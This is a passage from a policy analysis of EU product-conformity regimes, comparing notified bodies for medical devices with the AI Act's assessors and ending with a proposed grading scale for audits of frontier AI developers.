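Medical societies would like many more common specifications. The BioMed Alliance sees an "urgent need" for them and argues that, from a clinical perspective, harmonised standards are not an adequate substitute. The Commission has rarely adopted them, probably for practical reasons. It employs few people who could write a test protocol for an implant, and many of the outside experts already sit on standards committees. A European specification that differs from the international standard also means extra work for exporters.

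Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. It must also have cited no suitable standard and expect to cite none "within a reasonable period". CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines, so the first condition looks easy to meet for most of the ten topics. The second is harder to meet because the two organisations keep announcing that the standards are nearly ready, which can block common specifications for years.

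If the Commission adopted a specification under Article 41, it would have to repeal that specification once it cited a standard on the same subject. Companies might then need to adapt twice. For a hiring product that reaches the market in December 2027, that may still be less of a burden than guessing how to comply.

The Commission has issued interim guidelines for AI, covering banned practices and the definition of an AI system in February 2025 and general-purpose models that July. Regulators also published questions and answers on medical devices. None of these texts specifies a metric or threshold for "appropriate" accuracy.

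Guidance is faster to produce than a specification but tends to stay general. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, examined the official guidance on clinical evaluation for medical software. Under that guidance, readers should consider whether a study's data set and statistics were appropriate. It does not specifically cover a known weakness of medical AI, that developers often test a model on the same data set they trained it on. The notified bodies' own questionnaire does cover separate test data, so here the informal text was more precise than the official one.

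Regulators could also endorse a text that assessors have already written, as the Commission did with the smartcard industry's attack ratings. Endorsement gives an informal benchmark legal force without years of drafting, but it can preserve the benchmark's faults. A fixed review date limits how long those faults last. ENISA must evaluate each EU cybersecurity certification scheme at least every five years, and ISO reviews its standards on a similar cycle.

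Five years between reviews is far too long for frontier AI. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in that time. A review date also has little effect if nothing happens when officials miss it. An endorsement that lapsed after about 18 months would force somebody to revisit the text, although a busy regulator might simply renew it. Nobody seems to have measured whether expiry dates keep benchmarks strict.

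### Inspecting the notified bodies

Until 2013, each member state largely decided whether a notified body was good enough. After the PIP scandal, the Commission introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states inspect a notified body together with its national authority. Outside experts are therefore present if a country tries to protect its own notified bodies.

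The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 before the scandal to fewer than 60 by 2017. Some lost their designation, and others gave up or narrowed their scope, which suggests that the inspections had consequences.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025) covers issues that came up in joint assessments, many of them about pay and conflicts of interest. A notified body may not let its employees' pay depend on what they decide. Even a bonus for meeting general targets can be a problem if it rises with the average result, so inspectors should sample pay contracts at every level, from project handlers to the head of certification. A signed declaration that an employee has no conflict of interest is not enough by itself.

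Reviewers need at least two years' professional experience with the kind of device they assess, so notified bodies usually hire from industry. The rules also generally bar new reviewers from working on a former employer's products for three years, and reviewers may never assess a device they helped to design. These restrictions address loyalty to one company but can do little about an outlook that the whole industry shares. The pay rules don't stop the notified body itself from losing revenue when a dissatisfied client leaves.

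### Better decisions or longer queues?

The Medical Device Regulation made every notified body reapply for designation, under stricter requirements and with a joint assessment. Only about 20 had succeeded when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. The European Commission wrote in its December 2025 reform proposal that the very low number of bodies at the start "created bottlenecks".

The queues are well documented. About 61% of the applications that manufacturers had filed by the end of October 2024 were still open or had been withdrawn, assuming each application leads to one certificate. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, describes shortages, the withdrawal of critical devices and several extensions of the transition periods by legislators. A 2024 survey of 211 manufacturers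 by the trade association MedTech Europe found that launches of innovative devices in the EU had dropped by 33% among large companies and 19% among small ones. The association has an interest in portraying the rules as harmful, but even without its survey, the extensions show that the system could not cope.

There is much less evidence that decisions have improved. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical data before the device gets its certificate. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panels found critical flaws in evaluations that notified bodies had accepted, but that all of the devices still reached the market. The flaws included poorly designed studies, samples that were too small and weak plans for follow-up after sale.

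So even bodies that had passed a joint assessment accepted weak studies. It is unknown whether they accepted fewer than their predecessors did, because no such panel reviewed certificates before the new regulation. The panels also review only a small and difficult part of the market.

On this evidence, the stricter regime has clearly lengthened queues and perhaps improved decisions. But the fall in the number of notified bodies was only one cause of the delay. Within a few years, the EU also raised the evidence requirements, made notified bodies requalify and required new certificates for hundreds of thousands of existing devices. It could have designated the notified bodies first and then started the transition period for manufacturers. The AI Act risks repeating this mistake on a smaller scale, since notified bodies in regulated sectors can wait until January 2028 to apply for designation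 and the duties begin that August.

In a joint assessment, inspectors visit one body at a time, so they can find a badly run one but may not notice that two well-run bodies would reach opposite verdicts on the same gas pump.

### Assessors who compare notes

Coordination groups address this problem. Article 38 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up a group of notified bodies for high-risk AI, and national authorities must make sure that the bodies they designate take part. The idea is older than the Act. The lift assessors' group wrote the position paper that later helped Orona, and the medical device bodies wrote their AI questionnaire through their associations.

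Such groups can produce a common text quickly and at almost no public expense. They also tend to know where their members disagree. Team-NB coordinated four task forces, also open to non-members, to prepare the notified bodies' response to the device reform (Team-NB, 2026). One of them dealt with well-established technologies, equivalence and the exception that allows non-clinical data, the same points on which the eight reviewers of the gas pump disagreed.

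The same response was also lobbying, since the notified bodies were telling legislators how to regulate them. A group of assessors that decides what evidence is sufficient will naturally consider what its members' clients would accept, and patients are not represented in the group. If it agrees on a lenient position, assessments become more consistent but safety gets worse. A regulator who attends the meetings and can object would reduce this risk at little cost.

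Peer review works one level higher, between public authorities. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, at least two counterparts and the Commission must review each authority that supervises certification every five years. In the EUCC, the scheme for smartcards and other IT products, peers also assess the bodies that issue certificates at the highest level. Medical device law similarly provides for a peer review of each national authority every three years.

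Authorities have a reason to review each other rigorously, because a certificate issued carelessly in one country is valid in all the others. They also have a reason to be lenient, because the country they criticise this year may review them next year. Published results would show which motive is stronger, but there is little public evidence.

### Publishing decisions and changing who pays

The expert panels' criticism became known only because the EU publishes their opinions. Notified bodies' decisions stay confidential. In the US, enough of the FDA's files on cleared devices are public that researchers could trace DePuy's failed hip implant back to the earlier devices its clearance relied on.

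The danger in that example is that American manufacturers can look up lenient decisions and build on them. A European database might have the same effect, and applicants could also use it to find a lenient notified body. These risks would be smaller if the database also included refusals, the reasons for each decision and what later happened to the device. The BioMed Alliance (2025) wants clinical studies published in full, which would let doctors judge the evidence. This would also reveal less about how a company makes its device than publishing the whole technical file.

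A more modest remedy is to let manufacturers ask questions earlier. The Medical Device Coordination Group now distinguishes permitted "structured dialogue" about what a manufacturer must fulfil from forbidden advice about how to fulfil it. Before applying, the maker of the gas pump may discuss timetables, fees and applicable standards with a notified body. Only after applying may it ask whether its clinical data are sufficient or whether the exception for non-clinical data applies. If it dislikes the answer and withdraws, the notified body must inform the other notified bodies. This makes it harder to shop around for a favourable answer, but the maker still has to choose a notified body before it can find out whether its evidence is sufficient, which is what it most wants to know.

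Hardly anyone in Europe has tried central assignment. The closest example is the AI Act's special procedure for some biometric systems, in which the Commission seems to pick the notified body. The device reform would instead change the fees, cutting them for small manufacturers and letting the Commission set their level and structure. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments fear that this could put notified bodies in financial difficulty. Fixed fees would stop notified bodies from competing on price, but they could still compete on leniency and may be more tempted to do so.

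Industry often funds public assessors too. In 2025, company fees covered 91.5% of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) budget of about €600 million. But a drug company can't choose a friendlier assessor, and neither can a factory under Gujarat's new rules.

### Would one agency do better?

Since late 2024, nearly every group with a stake in medical devices has called for more central control. The position papers that Schönfelder and colleagues compared show that these groups disagree about its form.

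| Group | Central body it wants |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' associations | A new EU governance structure |
| National authorities | An agency |
| Notified bodies | A coordination office |
| Medical societies | A device division within the EMA |
| Members of the European Parliament | A central structure, or an office in the Commission's health department |
| Patient and hospital groups | A body for scientific coordination |

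Under all of them, notified bodies would still approve individual devices. The medical societies accept this because they consider the alternatives politically infeasible.

The main argument for an agency is that one body would be responsible for the result. At present, notified bodies, expert panels and national authorities each handle part of the work, and none has to explain why two similar devices received different decisions. An agency could pool scarce experts, write guidance that everyone follows, and give manufacturers advice that later binds the assessor. It could also record each decision so that later decisions can build on it.

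Supporters point to the EMA, whose central procedure one study found cut delays in launching medicines by 10.9 months. That is probably weak evidence about devices, because the procedure replaced separate national approvals, whereas a notified body's certificate is already valid throughout the Union.

One objection to an EU agency is that its mistakes would affect the whole EU. It may also come under political pressure, and Schönfelder and colleagues cite recent worries about the FDA, including rushed reviews, unbalanced advisory panels and the loss of experienced staff. A similar proposal failed before the current regulation, partly because of fears of high costs, and industry and patient representatives both opposed it. EU law also rules out a European copy of the FDA, because case law beginning with the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 bars the EU from giving an agency open-ended discretion over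 policy.

Schönfelder and colleagues favour the most centralised version they consider lawful, either a new agency or a strong division of the EMA. A coordination office would be easier to create, but in their view too weak to change much. Their argument has a gap, however. They write that the core problem will remain as long as individual notified bodies decide on innovative devices, yet their own table leaves product approval outside the new agency. Everything would then depend on whether its advice really bound the assessors. (One of them, Melvin, chairs the regulatory affairs committee of the BioMed Alliance, which campaigns for the EMA option.)

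The Commission's milder proposal of 16 December 2025 would keep notified bodies and make the EMA a secretariat to help national authorities coordinate. Expert panels would advise more often, and joint teams would help monitor notified bodies after designation. Governments broadly support closer oversight, but several worry about the cost of the joint teams.

Other parts of the proposal loosen the rules. Notified bodies would examine some types of device less, audit less often and make fewer unannounced visits, although announced visits were a large part of what went wrong at PIP. A new procedure for settling disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies could make verdicts more consistent, but only manufacturers have a reason to bring disputes, and they would challenge verdicts that are too strict, not lenient ones.

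The reform would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, which several governments support as a way to avoid duplication. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but its point about unannounced visits is valid regardless.

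Parliament's health committee voted to keep most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament plans to adopt its position in early 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments. In its opinion *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, asked legislators to keep notified bodies from diverging. The Commission's proposal may reduce their differences, but it doesn't require them to follow one another's decisions.

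### Grading the audits of AI developers

Frontier AI has neither notified bodies nor an agency that approves models. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an outsider can place in an auditor's conclusion.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. This is close to the better outside evaluations of recent years. At level 2, they get deeper access to the company as a whole, including internal documents and staff. At level 3, they verify much more for themselves. At level 4, they run continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them. This level is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier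 developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The scale would make audits easier to compare. Today a company can announce an "independent assessment" that lasted two weeks and used only the public product, and few readers will know how little such an assessment establishes. A stated level would also make it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny through redactions, because an auditor who couldn't see the relevant records could not claim a high level.

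But an assurance level measures how reliable an audit is, not how safe the audited system or company is. A level 3 audit might show, very reliably, that a company's safeguards are poor. The Common Criteria in cybersecurity also grade the depth of an evaluation, and they have caused the same confusion. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a respectable grade against a security profile that assumed users were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only the grade could easily have expected protection from determined hackers. AI audits would need an agreed list of claims to check, and the developers' own safety frameworks are the obvious source.

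No developer appears to have published an auditor's finding that it meets a particular level. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to provide more access than level 1, and OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors may too. But neither company has published enough to show which level the work would qualify for.

Higher levels of auditing have drawbacks beyond auditors' fees. Auditors who can see a company's models, security systems and unreleased research are a security risk, and few are both qualified and independent. Continuous audits may also bring auditors too close to the staff they work beside. Rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer appoint them would help.
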